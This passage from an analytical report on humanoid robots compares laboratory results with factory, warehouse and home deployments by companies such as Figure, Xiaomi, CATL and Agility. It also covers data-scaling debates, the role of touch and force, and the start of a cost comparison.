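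Progress on tidying is harder to judge. The bedroom demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed were slow, and the videos were often sped up by as much as ten times. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* has since answered the doubt about speed by showing two humanoids tidying a bedroom, including the bed, in under two minutes. But Figure's robots finished only 56% of their later trials in unfamiliar homes, so "validated in lab" still seems the right rating for tidying.

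Learned models are further along in order packing. In an account that Physical Intelligence published in February 2026, a customer reported that success and throughput had risen with each new model. The customer still used a remote team to help the robots when necessary.

### Napkins and keys

DYNA Robotics ran its DYNA-1 model for 24 hours without human intervention. It folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%, which means about five bad folds. Rivière and Denain also report that one of the company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check.

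Physical Intelligence attempted a much more varied set of tasks, the "Olympic" events that roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed for humanoids, which include using a key and spreading peanut butter. The company's robots averaged 52% success and completed 72% of the steps. Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, because he had expected the key and the peanut butter to require a sense of force.

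The gap between 99.4% and 52% doesn't show which company's model is better, because the tasks and the amount of work differed. Napkins are soft and alike, and a robot that folds one badly can still start another, whereas a key must enter the lock at the right angle to open the door. Physical Intelligence also collected less than nine hours of data for most of its tasks and did not do everything it could to raise the success rates.

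Its own folding results show the effect of variety more directly. Rivière and Denain cite 95% for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. A company selling a folding robot to a hotel laundry can choose the towels it will fold, but it can't choose what a family will give the robot.

### Why laboratory figures mislead in both directions

Companies publish their good demonstrations and may not say how many attempts each one took, as with Figure's dishwasher video. Researchers can also unintentionally make a model look more reliable than it is by putting objects back after each attempt, keeping the lighting constant and starting from positions close to those in the training data. A robot at work has to start each cycle from whatever state the previous one left.

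*Habilis-β* (2026) reports tests in which each model worked continuously for an hour and people stepped in when it got stuck. π0.5, fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations, succeeded in 19.6% of its attempts and averaged 46 seconds between interventions. Fine-tuning it on recordings of free play and repeated work cycles instead raised its success rate to 67.5% and the number of tasks it completed in the hour from 19 to 79, but it still needed help about every 95 seconds.

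The same result shows how a test can understate a model's ability. Much of the fault in the first run lay in π0.5's training data, but anyone who saw only that run would have thought the model almost useless for the job. The academic tests on single arms used no more than about a hundred demonstrations for most tasks, and sometimes poor hardware, because researchers rarely have a company's budget. Their scores measure what a small team can achieve with a public model, which may be well below what its developer could.

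A test can also be designed to produce weak results, as Toyota's was, because a test that every model passes cannot show which models are better. LIBERO now has this problem, and models that score 97% and 98% on it perform very differently at other positions.

Independent testing would help, but it takes a lot of labor. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that people have to reset a real robot's surroundings after each attempt, which a language-model test does not require. It also describes a shared leaderboard, RoboArena, where some teams volunteered to test pairs of models but often left the evaluations unfinished.

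### The comparison that is missing

A maker choosing between learned and engineered control needs to know which works better on the same job. A warehouse arm's 99% and a VLA's 56% on a cheap table-top arm don't show this, because the tasks, robots and budgets all differed.

For a fair comparison, a maker would put both systems at the same station, with the same parts and time limit, and give the two teams equal budgets. Testers would count every human intervention over several shifts. Partway through, they would change something, such as the size of the boxes, and record how long each team took to get its system working again. The test would favour engineered control if nothing changed, and the general model if too much did.

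Very few published tests compare learned models with engineered control. Yu and Qiu, Lou and colleagues, and the Toyota team all compared learned models with one another. The Siemens study didn't include a scripted system for comparison. The AgiBot X2 test included a modular humanoid system without a VLA, but its 64% success rate is far below what a factory would accept, so it is unlikely to represent the best engineered control.

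A maker would need about 2,300 attempts with each system to have an 80% chance of telling a 98% success rate from a 99% one. At 76 seconds per attempt, that would take six shifts per system. Clustered failures would lengthen the test, perhaps several times over, but a company with one willing customer could still finish it within a few months.

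## What humanoids have done in factories, warehouses and homes

Robots doing paid work face conditions that laboratories rarely reproduce, but the figures from this work are harder to trust. Nearly all come from the robot's maker or the company using it, and both want the project to look successful.

The table compares six jobs. BMW tried Figure's second humanoid, Figure 02, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, uses its own humanoid in its car factory. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, uses humanoids to plug in connectors. Walker S2 is UBTECH's industrial humanoid. A dash marks a detail missing from that row's sources.

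| Robot and job | Control | Work done | Success rate | Speed against a person | Human help | Changes to the site | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW: loading sheet metal | Neural networks | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours | Target above 99% | – | Target of none | Barriers, better 5G | Figure, BMW |
| Xiaomi: loading nuts | VLA | Three-hour run in March 2026 | 98%, up from 90.2% | Matched the line's 76-second cycle | – | – | Xiaomi |
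| Xiaomi: sorting console side covers | General-purpose model | One eight-hour shift | 90% in July 2026 | Met the day's production requirement | – | – | Xiaomi |
| CATL: plugging in battery connectors | VLA | – | Above 99% | Equal to a skilled worker | – | – | CATL |
| Digit at GXO: moving totes | Script and learned balance | Over 100,000 totes by November 2025 | About 98% "while on-task" | – | – | Guarded cell | Agility |
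| Walker S2: stacking boxes, checking quality | Layered design | – | – | 30–50% of a person's output | – | Battery-swap station | UBTECH |

The column for human help has the fewest entries, but it is the most important one for a customer who hopes to save labour, because a robot can have a high success rate and still need someone nearby all day.

### Sheet metal at BMW

Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture, where industrial robots welded them. Figure and BMW say it loaded more than 90,000 parts for about 30,000 cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about one part every 50 seconds.

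Figure had aimed for a faster pace of 84 seconds per three-part cycle, which would have come to about 160,000 parts in the same time. The average probably understates the robot's final speed, because engineers were still improving the system for much of the trial and a robot on a production line has to wait for other machines. Figure said the forearm failed most often, so hardware caused trouble as well as software.

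The company's other targets were more than 99% correct placements per shift and no human interventions. Only a record of each shift could show how often the robot met them. At 99% accuracy, it would have misplaced about 900 of the 90,000 parts.

BMW also adapted the site by adding barriers and improving its 5G coverage. The barriers kept people away from the robot, so the trial did little to show whether it could work beside them, which also depends on safety rules. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (June 2026) reported that BMW was expanding its humanoid testing at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany. The company evidently saw enough promise to continue, but it was still only testing the robots.

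### Xiaomi's two stations

Xiaomi has published the clearest record of improvement at a single station. Its robot loads self-tapping nuts on both sides of a workstation. The robot's success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, leaving it one percentage point behind human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

If people get 99% of the work right, the robot fails twice as often, about eight times a shift compared with their four. The robot and human figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the human one is the share of work that passes inspection. But the robot's failure rate fell by almost four-fifths in four months, which is fast progress for a machine on a real line.

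The 98% figure covers work on both sides of the station, according to 钛媒体's *小米披露机器人进厂新进展*. If an attempt counts as a success only when both sides succeed, and the two sides fail independently, the robot succeeds on each side about 99% of the time.

In July the company also introduced two tasks, sorting the side covers of the car's centre console and folding parts bins for reuse. The robot succeeded 90% of the time at each. The covers are harder to handle than nuts because they bend in the gripper.

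By November the robot had worked a full eight-hour shift at the cover-sorting station. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reported that it met the day's production requirement and corrected its own errors. The report gives no new success rate or count of parts or interventions. The completed shift does not mean that the success rate had reached 98% there too, because a robot that drops one cover in ten could still meet its quota if the line leaves it enough time to pick up the dropped ones.

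Xiaomi is both the robot's maker and its customer, so it can redesign a fixture, move a camera or tolerate a week of poor results when an outside buyer might not. This makes the factory a good place to develop a robot, but nobody has to decide whether the robot's work is worth the price.

### Connectors at CATL

CATL announced in December 2025 that humanoids were working at its battery plant in Luoyang. The robot, Xiaomo, developed by the Chinese company Spirit AI, plugs test connectors into finished battery packs. The voltage is high enough to endanger a person, so CATL has a safety reason to automate the job as well as a financial one.

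Inserting a connector is hard for a robot's hands because the cable is flexible, the plug must enter at the right angle, and pushing too hard can damage it. CATL says the robot's VLA adjusts when the parts are out of position, inserts more than 99% of connectors successfully, and works as fast as a skilled worker. If those figures are right, this is the best result for a VLA in the table. An outside measurement would be stronger evidence, particularly if it counted how often a person stepped in.

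CATL has also accepted a robot from a second supplier, Galbot. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that the Galbot S1 passed acceptance on a CATL production line in March 2026, two months after its launch. Galbot develops VLAs specifically for industrial sites. The S1 has two arms on a wheeled base, so its acceptance is evidence about learned handling, not walking. The same article says that groups of AgiBot's G2 robots are working on lines that make consumer electronics and car parts.

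### Digit and Walker S2

Digit has done the best-documented work for an outside customer. GXO began paying for the robots in June 2024, and by November 2025 they had moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch. That is an average of fewer than 300 per weekday.

One person could move that many totes in a few hours. The low average may reflect short operating hours at the start, a small number of robots or a limited supply of totes, but Agility's headline total isn't enough to tell which. The total does show that Digit kept working for well over a year at a site Agility did not own, before GXO agreed to use it in two more warehouses.

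Digit did this work in a guarded cell. Pras Velagapudi said that every humanoid still worked in one in July 2026, which suggests that the sites with a dash in the table's column for site changes had similar arrangements.

Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, said in January 2026 that the company's humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At 40%, a robot would need 20 hours to do what a person does in eight. UBTECH's Walker S2 can work that long because it changes its own battery, but the factory has to install a swap station and have work for the robot at night.

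UBTECH delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of 2026, mostly to customers in car and electronics manufacturing, and raised its 2026 forecast for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to 杨. Neither figure measures how many of the robots work a full shift or how much each one gets done.

### Atlas, Optimus and the orders still to come

Boston Dynamics and Tesla have some of the best-known humanoids, but their robots have done little paid work. When Boston Dynamics presented the production version of Atlas in January 2026, it had already committed that year's robots to its parent company, Hyundai, and to Google DeepMind. Both companies are helping to develop the robot, so supplying them differs from an ordinary sale. Hyundai planned to start using Atlas at its car plant in Georgia in 2028, first to put parts in order for assembly.

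Tesla's Optimus was at a similar stage. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2026 that Optimus had done some basic tasks in the company's factories but was still in research and development and not in significant use there. Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, out of more than 13,000 worldwide, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported by Fortune (2026).

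Large orders can make the industry look further along than it is. In November 2026 GXO and Apptronik announced a plan for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the companies will begin a new round of trials in 2027, covering picking, packing, sorting and moving cases, and will judge each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operation. If the robots meet the targets, the first deployment will follow in North America in late 2027.

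Apptronik has worked with GXO since 2024 and will have spent about three years on trials before the first robots of the larger rollout arrive. Under the plan, GXO has few obligations if the robots perform poorly. Agility's order for 1,000 robots also depends on milestones.

Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Toyota plans a far larger deployment of 400,000 humanoids at its production sites worldwide. That is more than ten times the number all makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

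Even a working installation may not last. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robot arms for its warehouses. Four months later, an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), stated that Amazon no longer used the system, although the underlying technology would continue in other projects. Amazon has far more experience with warehouse robots than any humanoid maker, so buyers can expect some humanoid projects to end the same way.

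### Where most humanoids go

The research firm Counterpoint estimated that manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. AgiBot had 28.8% of the quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1% and UBTECH 19.8%, according to Infox.ru. Most of the growth came from shops, amusement parks and public transport.

The third-quarter reports do not break down the 16,000 robots by use, but Counterpoint Research's figures for the first half of the year, which cover more than 22,000 humanoids, allow an estimate. More than 60% of those humanoids, or at least 13,200, were for entertainment and performance or for research and data production. About 19% (4,200) were for guiding visitors and serving in shops, 13% (about 2,900) for manufacturing, and 5% (about 1,100) for warehousing and logistics.

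If the shares had stayed the same, about 3,000 of the third quarter's robots would have gone to guiding and retail, and about 2,900 to manufacturing and logistics combined. The true number for guiding and retail is probably higher, since these uses were growing fastest. Entertainment is harder to estimate because Counterpoint's published total combines it with research.

A maker's total can be a misleading guide to how many humanoids work in factories. UBTECH's share of the third quarter works out at about 3,200 humanoids, three times as many as in the whole first half, but Infox.ru attributes the company's growth to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors. Similarly, AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026.

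Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three for the first half of the year: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. These groups may disagree about whether a robot on wheels is a humanoid, or about when a robot counts as shipped.

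The sources also categorize uses differently. TechNode (2026) reported that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of the 19,100, whereas Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing and logistics add up to 18%. Both can be right if "commercial" includes shops, tour guides and hired performers. IDC (2026), another research firm, supports the lower estimate of industrial work, having found more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, with only early pilots in manufacturing and logistics.

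Some makers already earn a profit from these customers. Unitree, whose main market is research and education, made a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). These customers don't need 99.9% reliability. A dancing robot can repeat a prepared routine, and a university may buy a robot precisely because its software is unfinished.

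Service work can nevertheless become routine. Galbot's pharmacy robots, a joint project with the Chinese delivery company Meituan, have moved from a pilot to regular operation. A pharmacy is more varied than a tote-moving station, but its packages are rigid, labelled and mostly on known shelves. Most industrial projects are still experimental, according to Counterpoint's Ethan Qi, cited by Infox.ru. Counterpoint expects wider use in the first half of 2027.

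### Amazon's model on 500 robots

A general model is easier to use in paid work if it does not also have to control a humanoid. In December 2026 Amazon presented FAR-1, which it runs on about 500 production robots. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes a model with 62 billion parameters that recognises objects, estimates distances and follows movement over time. It can also generate images of what the cameras are likely to see next.

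FAR-1 is designed as a base model for robots that move around and robots that handle objects. Engineers have often used separate programs to identify an object, estimate its depth and locate it relative to other things. FAR-1 does all three in one network. On one test of outlining objects in images, it scored 58.1 against 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialised model from Meta.

The model can produce a short answer of 34 tokens within 200 milliseconds of receiving a new camera image. That is about five answers a second, close to the rate of the top layer in Figure's first Helix. This is fast enough to choose an object or detect a blocked path but much too slow to keep a humanoid balanced, so Amazon's design fits the combined approach.

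FAR-1's production trial on 500 robots is larger than most humanoid projects, but it covers only about one in 2,000 of Amazon's robots, whose number passed one million in 2025. Much of that fleet rolls on wheels. One type, Hercules, can lift up to 567 kilograms of stock, according to The Robot Report. A perception error may make a wheeled robot stop or pick the wrong item, but it won't make the robot fall over.

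AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that VLAs are also already used commercially by Telexistence, a Japanese company that makes robots to restock convenience stores. The job involves many different products but a fixed set of shelves.

### A home robot with a person on call

Homes are the hardest setting where companies have tried to sell humanoids. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025. 1X designed NEO to do some chores by itself. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely. The owner must approve the session and can mark parts of the home that the robot may not enter.

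Remote help lets 1X sell a robot before its software can handle every chore. It also provides recorded examples of jobs the software cannot yet do. But a customer who sees a clean kitchen cannot tell how much of the work the robot did by itself. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person controlled it in every task she saw, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

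NEO is slow even when a person controls it, so better AI alone would not make it as quick as a person. Its hands, its sensors and the operator's limited sense of touch also slow it down. The useful measure of autonomy would be minutes of remote control per hour of chores, tracked over time. This would also help a customer estimate the cost of the remote staff.

Xiaomi is testing home robots but not selling them yet. Gasgoo reports that the company is piloting its general model in its Youth Apartments, where a robot carries out sequences of chores that last more than 30 minutes, cover three rooms and include over 50 different tasks. This is much broader than loading nuts, but Gasgoo gives no success rate. If the robot succeeded at each task 98% of the time, the success rate for loading nuts, it would complete 50 tasks in a row only 36% of the time.

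### Which methods have done the paid work

Humanoids have done most of their paid work so far using proven control, though that includes a good deal of learning. Digit relies on a script and a trained balance network. Most of the humanoids shipped in 2026 went to performances, research and visitor services, where makers can rely on trained balance and prepared movements. 杨 attributes AgiBot's and Unitree's lead in small humanoids partly to their tools for creating content, which suggests that customers want robots they can program for a show more than ones that can work out a new task.

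Learned control of the hands is now entering factories as well. CATL and Xiaomi both report VLAs at working stations with success rates of 98% or more, and Galbot's robot has passed a customer's acceptance test. Although the companies supplied the figures themselves, these results make it hard to doubt that a VLA can do some factory jobs for a full shift, which was still reasonable to doubt a year or two earlier.

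The factory robots use general models for narrow jobs. Each job in the table has a fixed station, familiar parts and a known standard of success, conditions that also favour a scripted robot. A VLA may still be the better choice there if it can handle flexible cables or covers that engineers would struggle to describe in code. Success at one station is evidence that a general model can learn one job well, but it is much weaker evidence that a robot can move to a new job without months of work, which is the main commercial promise of such models.

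Xiaomi's nut-loading robot took four months to rise from 90.2% to 98%, while the two newer tasks started at 90%. If the next tasks reach 98% in a few weeks, the shared model is probably saving effort, but if each takes another four months, the VLA will have replaced programming with training that also takes months.

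## Whether more data will close the reliability gap

Supporters of general models expect each new job to take less training than the last, because the model will have learned from more recorded movement. There is still little recorded movement compared with the text available to language models, and Ken Goldberg estimates the gap at 100,000 years' worth of data.

### Where the 100,000 years comes from

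Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated how long a person would need to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The sum is easy to reproduce for text. Language models process text as tokens, and four tokens make about three English words. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. For a model trained on 17.5 trillion, the calculation is:

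17.5 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 13.1 trillion words

13.1 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute = 52.5 billion minutes, or about 100,000 years

The estimate assumes a person who reads around the clock. At eight hours a day, the reading would take 300,000 years. The estimate depends even more on which language model is chosen. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which a person reading around the clock could finish in 1,700 years. At the same rate, all the good public text in the world (about 300 trillion tokens) would take 1.7 million years.

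Goldberg's warning that general-purpose robots could be 100,000 years away assumed that companies would keep recording about one year of robot data per year. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording day and night would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years, or in 30 years if each robot worked one eight-hour shift a day. A fleet of that size is now plausible, since makers ship more than 10,000 humanoids a quarter, although few of them do factory or warehouse work.

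An hour of reading is probably not comparable to an hour of movement. A reader takes in 20,000 tokens an hour, while a robot that records 14 joint angles 50 times a second produces 2.5 million numbers, plus video. But most of those numbers are nearly the same as the ones before, and recording a robot handling a napkin for the 500th time adds little to the first 499 recordings.

People also need far less data. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, or 12 years of continuous recording, and can handle almost anything in a kitchen. Evolution gave people a head start, and a robot model gets a partial one from its training on pictures and text. Goldberg, however, told The Robot Report that robots will need much more than 100,000 years of data because movement is more complex than language. Neither argument gives a reliable number. The 100,000-year estimate is based on how much data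 language models have used, which may be very different from how much a robot needs.

### Four places to get the data

Teleoperation records camera images together with the position of every motor, so the data matches what the robot's body can do. But each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. Recording 100,000 years of data would take about 440,000 operators working full-time for a year, and Potter adds that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

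Operators also usually cannot feel what the robot is touching. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson's guess that this kind of training gives a precision of one to three centimetres and little finger control beyond opening and closing the hand, which is enough for handling towels.

Simulation can record everything, including contact forces that no camera captures. Once engineers have built the virtual objects, producing more data takes only more computing. But simulated contact physics is still too crude for most work with the hands, and running a simulator for longer does not correct its errors.

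Video of people is the largest source of training data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, according to Goldberg, but flat video doesn't show precisely how fingers move in three dimensions. He doesn't expect researchers to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. Companies therefore make their own recordings. For Figure's *Project Go-Big*, people wore cameras at home, and a robot trained only on their video learned to walk through cluttered rooms to a fridge on command. Walking to a fridge requires only a speed and a direction, so it is much easier to learn from video than opening the fridge.

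Figure's collection of human behaviour, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. This is equivalent to 2,100 people recording continuously. At that rate, Figure would take 48 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

Some developers collect data from people using a robot's gripper, which removes part of the difference between a human hand and a robot's. Generalist uses "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements as well as images, and had collected more than half a million hours of data by April 2026, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, including data from a similar handheld gripper. People can use the pincers without a robot, but the recordings contain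 nothing about a humanoid's legs or balance.

Robots at work can record real objects and their own mistakes while customers pay for their time. Goldberg notes that thousands of industrial robots already run around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, partly because a welding robot makes the same movements all day. Ambi's sorting machines handle more varied objects, and he reports that their data also helped the company develop package stacking, a very different skill. This is some evidence that data from one narrow job can help with another, but working robots cannot supply examples of jobs that no robot can do yet.

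| Collection | Reported size or rate | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset, August 2025 | – | About 1 |
| Xiaomi's training data | Over 100,000 hours | 11 |
| Ambi's machines, over four years | – | 22 |
| Generalist's data hands | Over 500,000 hours | 57 |
| Index, at the September 2026 rate | 35 minutes a second | 2,100 added each year |
| YouTube | – | 35,000 |

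The two largest entries record people instead of robots, and an hour of data is more useful from some sources than from others. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations were enough for a robot to handle varied packages on a conveyor. Variety can matter more than volume. When Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 without the recordings from fixed robots in many other homes, the share of instructions it followed in unfamiliar conditions fell from 94% to 33%.

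### What scale has achieved so far

Developers of language models can predict roughly how much more data will help, because a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the data grows. In November 2025, Generalist claimed in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* to have found a scaling law for robots. It later wrote that every task it tracked had improved together.

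Its next model, GEN-1, gives the strongest evidence that pretraining can make a robot reliable. The full model almost always succeeded at simple tasks that the version without pretraining usually failed. A third model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, the robot also did this with a banana. If this works widely, a maker will need much less data for each new job, but the robot may still fail often.

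Xiaomi tested the effect of data more systematically, though limited computing restricted it to about 20,000 hours of recordings, a fifth of its collection. It trained the same five-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of those hours. The error in the model's predicted movements fell as the data grew. Increasing the model from two billion to ten billion parameters also reduced it, but by less.

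In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 on full humanoids in 30 rented homes near San Francisco. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, with 140 trials per chore. The robots made the bed in 67% of their trials, folded and put away four towels in 62%, and picked up all 13 to 15 toys in 40%. Any safety intervention or overrun counted as a failure.

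The comparison model, which had the same design and the same training on the chores but no pretraining on Index, succeeded in 9% of trials. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), and none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index. The gain therefore came mostly from other activities, as supporters of broad training had predicted.

Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, a rival developing a home robot, pointed out that Figure's robots failed nearly half the time. His company reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding laundry, or 99.1%. But each of those attempts involved one garment, while Figure's robots had to fold four towels. If the towels were independent, 62% for four implies about 89% for each, which narrows the gap from about 37 percentage points to about 10. Nikolai Ensslen, another rival developing humanoid systems, said the results proved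 that imitation learning doesn't generalise, since a system that generalises should work every time. That standard is too strict, because a sixfold gain in unfamiliar homes is clear evidence of generalisation. Zhao's complaint about reliability is more serious for a robot maker.

Figure also claims a scaling law. It trained models on four portions of Index, each twice the size of the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell every time. The first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the whole range. But Figure gives success rates only for a model trained on Index and one trained without it, so they don't show whether doubling the data would raise success from 56% to 60% or to 80%. Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee success, because the UR5 arm in Montreal drifted off course even though its model predicted recorded movements well.

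### Gains from practice

A robot can also improve through reinforcement learning, without new demonstrations. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) raised a UR5 arm's average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, with all the practice inside a learned simulator.

They started from a weakness in a world-action model. During fine-tuning, the share of its predicted videos that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%. A second model then predicted what the accompanying movements would actually do, and no more than 13% of those predictions ended in success. The first model could picture the finished job much better than it could do it. Qiao and colleagues turned this mismatch into a score:

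reward = −a × (difference between the two videos) − b × (difference between the final predicted frame and a picture of the finished task)

The differences are mean squared pixel differences, weighted by a and b. The program generated 16 attempts from each starting scene, then adjusted the network towards those that scored above average. Both video predictors stayed fixed, so only better movements could raise the score.

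On the real arm, the success rate rose from 33% to 83% for nesting four cups, from 22% to 68% for closing a laptop, and from 23% to 49% for sliding a T-shaped block into position. The arm put the right toy duck in a basket in all 60 attempts, enough to show a true success rate of at least 95%. π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, averaged 61.4%.

Overall, practice cut failures by a little more than half, about as much as RECAP did on its hardest tasks. But when the researchers continued training on the laptop task, the reward kept rising while the predicted success rate peaked and then fell. They suspect the movements had become too different from those the predictor had learned from. Practice in a learned simulator can therefore stop helping once the robot behaves in ways the simulator doesn't predict well.

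### The objection from touch and force

Rodney Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks most humanoid developers are collecting the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture each of them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. But there is no standard way to record a touch, store it and play it back to someone else, so developers do not know which parts of it a network needs.

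Brooks illustrates why touch matters with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. She took four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised, fumbling and dropping matches. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and video records none of their signals.

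The woman did light the match, though. She could still feel forces through her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice. The experiment suggests that a hand with little sense of touch will be slow and clumsy, as many robots are, but not that it will be useless.

Pulkit Agrawal of MIT argues that a robot can control position without controlling force if it moves slowly, but at human speed its heavy, stiff arms turn small errors into hard impacts. Scott Kuindersma told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals needed for intelligent force control. He thinks calling force control essential for every useful task would be an overstatement, but he sees no future for useful autonomous humanoids that control only position.

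Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind accepts that VLAs basically learn to move between poses, but says this has worked better than expected: "We've been surprised ourselves at how far you can push it." Holson was also surprised by what robots could do without a sense of force, which supports her view. So does CATL's success with connectors, although that was at a single fixed station. Still, Parada concedes that even an "internet-sized" dataset of positions would very likely leave more work to do, because people also feel the resistance when they open a bottle.

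Tedrake replies that today's machines are already very capable under teleoperation. This is a good argument against blaming the motors, but a weaker one against Brooks, because the human operator has spent decades learning how objects feel and can guess from a picture how hard to grip. Teleoperated robots can also be very slow, as 1X's NEO was with the dishwasher.

Makers can add the missing sensors. Figure says fingertip sensors and palm cameras let its robot pick out single pills and dispense precise volumes from a syringe. Agrawal's group has built a glove with a robot hand attached, and the wearer feels some of the forces on the hand's joints while its touch sensors record. But almost no such recordings exist yet, and the thousands of years of human video cannot supply them. If touch proves necessary, the useful part of the existing data is much smaller than the total.

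### The last few failures in a thousand

In Figure's trials, pretraining multiplied successes by six but cut failures only from 91% to 44%, or about half. To reach one failure in a thousand, Figure would have to halve the rate almost nine more times. A simple formula shows what that might take:

failure rate = F + c × N^(−α)

Suppose a robot's failure rate is F + cN^(−α), where N is the amount of data. F is the failure rate that would remain however much data of the same kind developers added, and they would have to measure c and α. If F is zero and α is 1, going from 99% to 99.9% success takes ten times the data. It takes 100 times the data if α is 0.5, and 10,000 times if α is 0.25. Figure's and Xiaomi's curves show prediction error, so neither gives α for completed tasks.

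The touch objection amounts to a claim that F is above zero for data from cameras alone. This is hard to test with early results. Suppose the failure rate starts at Figure's 44% and α is 0.5. With eight times the data, it falls to 15.6% if there is no floor and to 16.2% if the floor is 1%, a difference too small to detect in a few hundred trials. With 10,000 times the data, the rates are 0.44% and 1.43%, a difference a factory would notice every day.

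More data from routine operation adds mostly routine cases. If a certain jam happens once in 10,000 cycles, a maker needs about a million cycles to record 100 examples. At 76 seconds per cycle, one robot would need more than two years of continuous work to do this, while a fleet of 10,000 would need about two hours. Large working fleets are therefore the most promising source of data on the rare failures that remain in the jobs they already do, which favours Goldberg's plan of selling narrow robots first.

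An experiment could settle much of this. A company would train one model on datasets of several sizes, as Figure did, but measure how often the robot failed to complete tasks in unfamiliar places, including jobs that depend on force, such as opening jars. It would then repeat the series with touch and force recordings added. If the failure rate fell steadily to well below 1% with cameras alone, more camera data would be enough for those jobs. If it levelled off with cameras alone but kept falling with touch and force data, Brooks would be right. If it levelled off in both cases, the problem would probably be the robot's hands or the model's design.

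Figure would need about 9,400 attempts with each version to tell a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.25%, and more if failures cluster. The company says it has built more than 350 of its current robots, so each robot would have to make about 27 attempts per version.

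## What each course costs

A company must pay for data on this scale long before its robots bring in revenue. To compare that spending with the cost of programming jobs one at a time, it has to separate its fixed costs, which it pays no matter how little the robots work, from its running costs.

The main fixed cost of proven control is the engineering for each task, while the main fixed costs of a general model are data collection, computing for training and specialist staff. The running costs are the robot, its onboard computer and power, the network, maintenance, remote helpers and failures. Much of the running cost is the same either way, because a robot's arms and legs cost the same whatever software controls them.

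### Engineering one job at a time

Makers rarely publish what they spend on programming a job, and Damion Shelton's estimate of "many months" for a new Digit application is only a rough guide. If two engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, take a year to program, install and test a job, their labor costs $400,000. A second job of the same kind should cost less because the engineers can reuse some of the grasps and checks.

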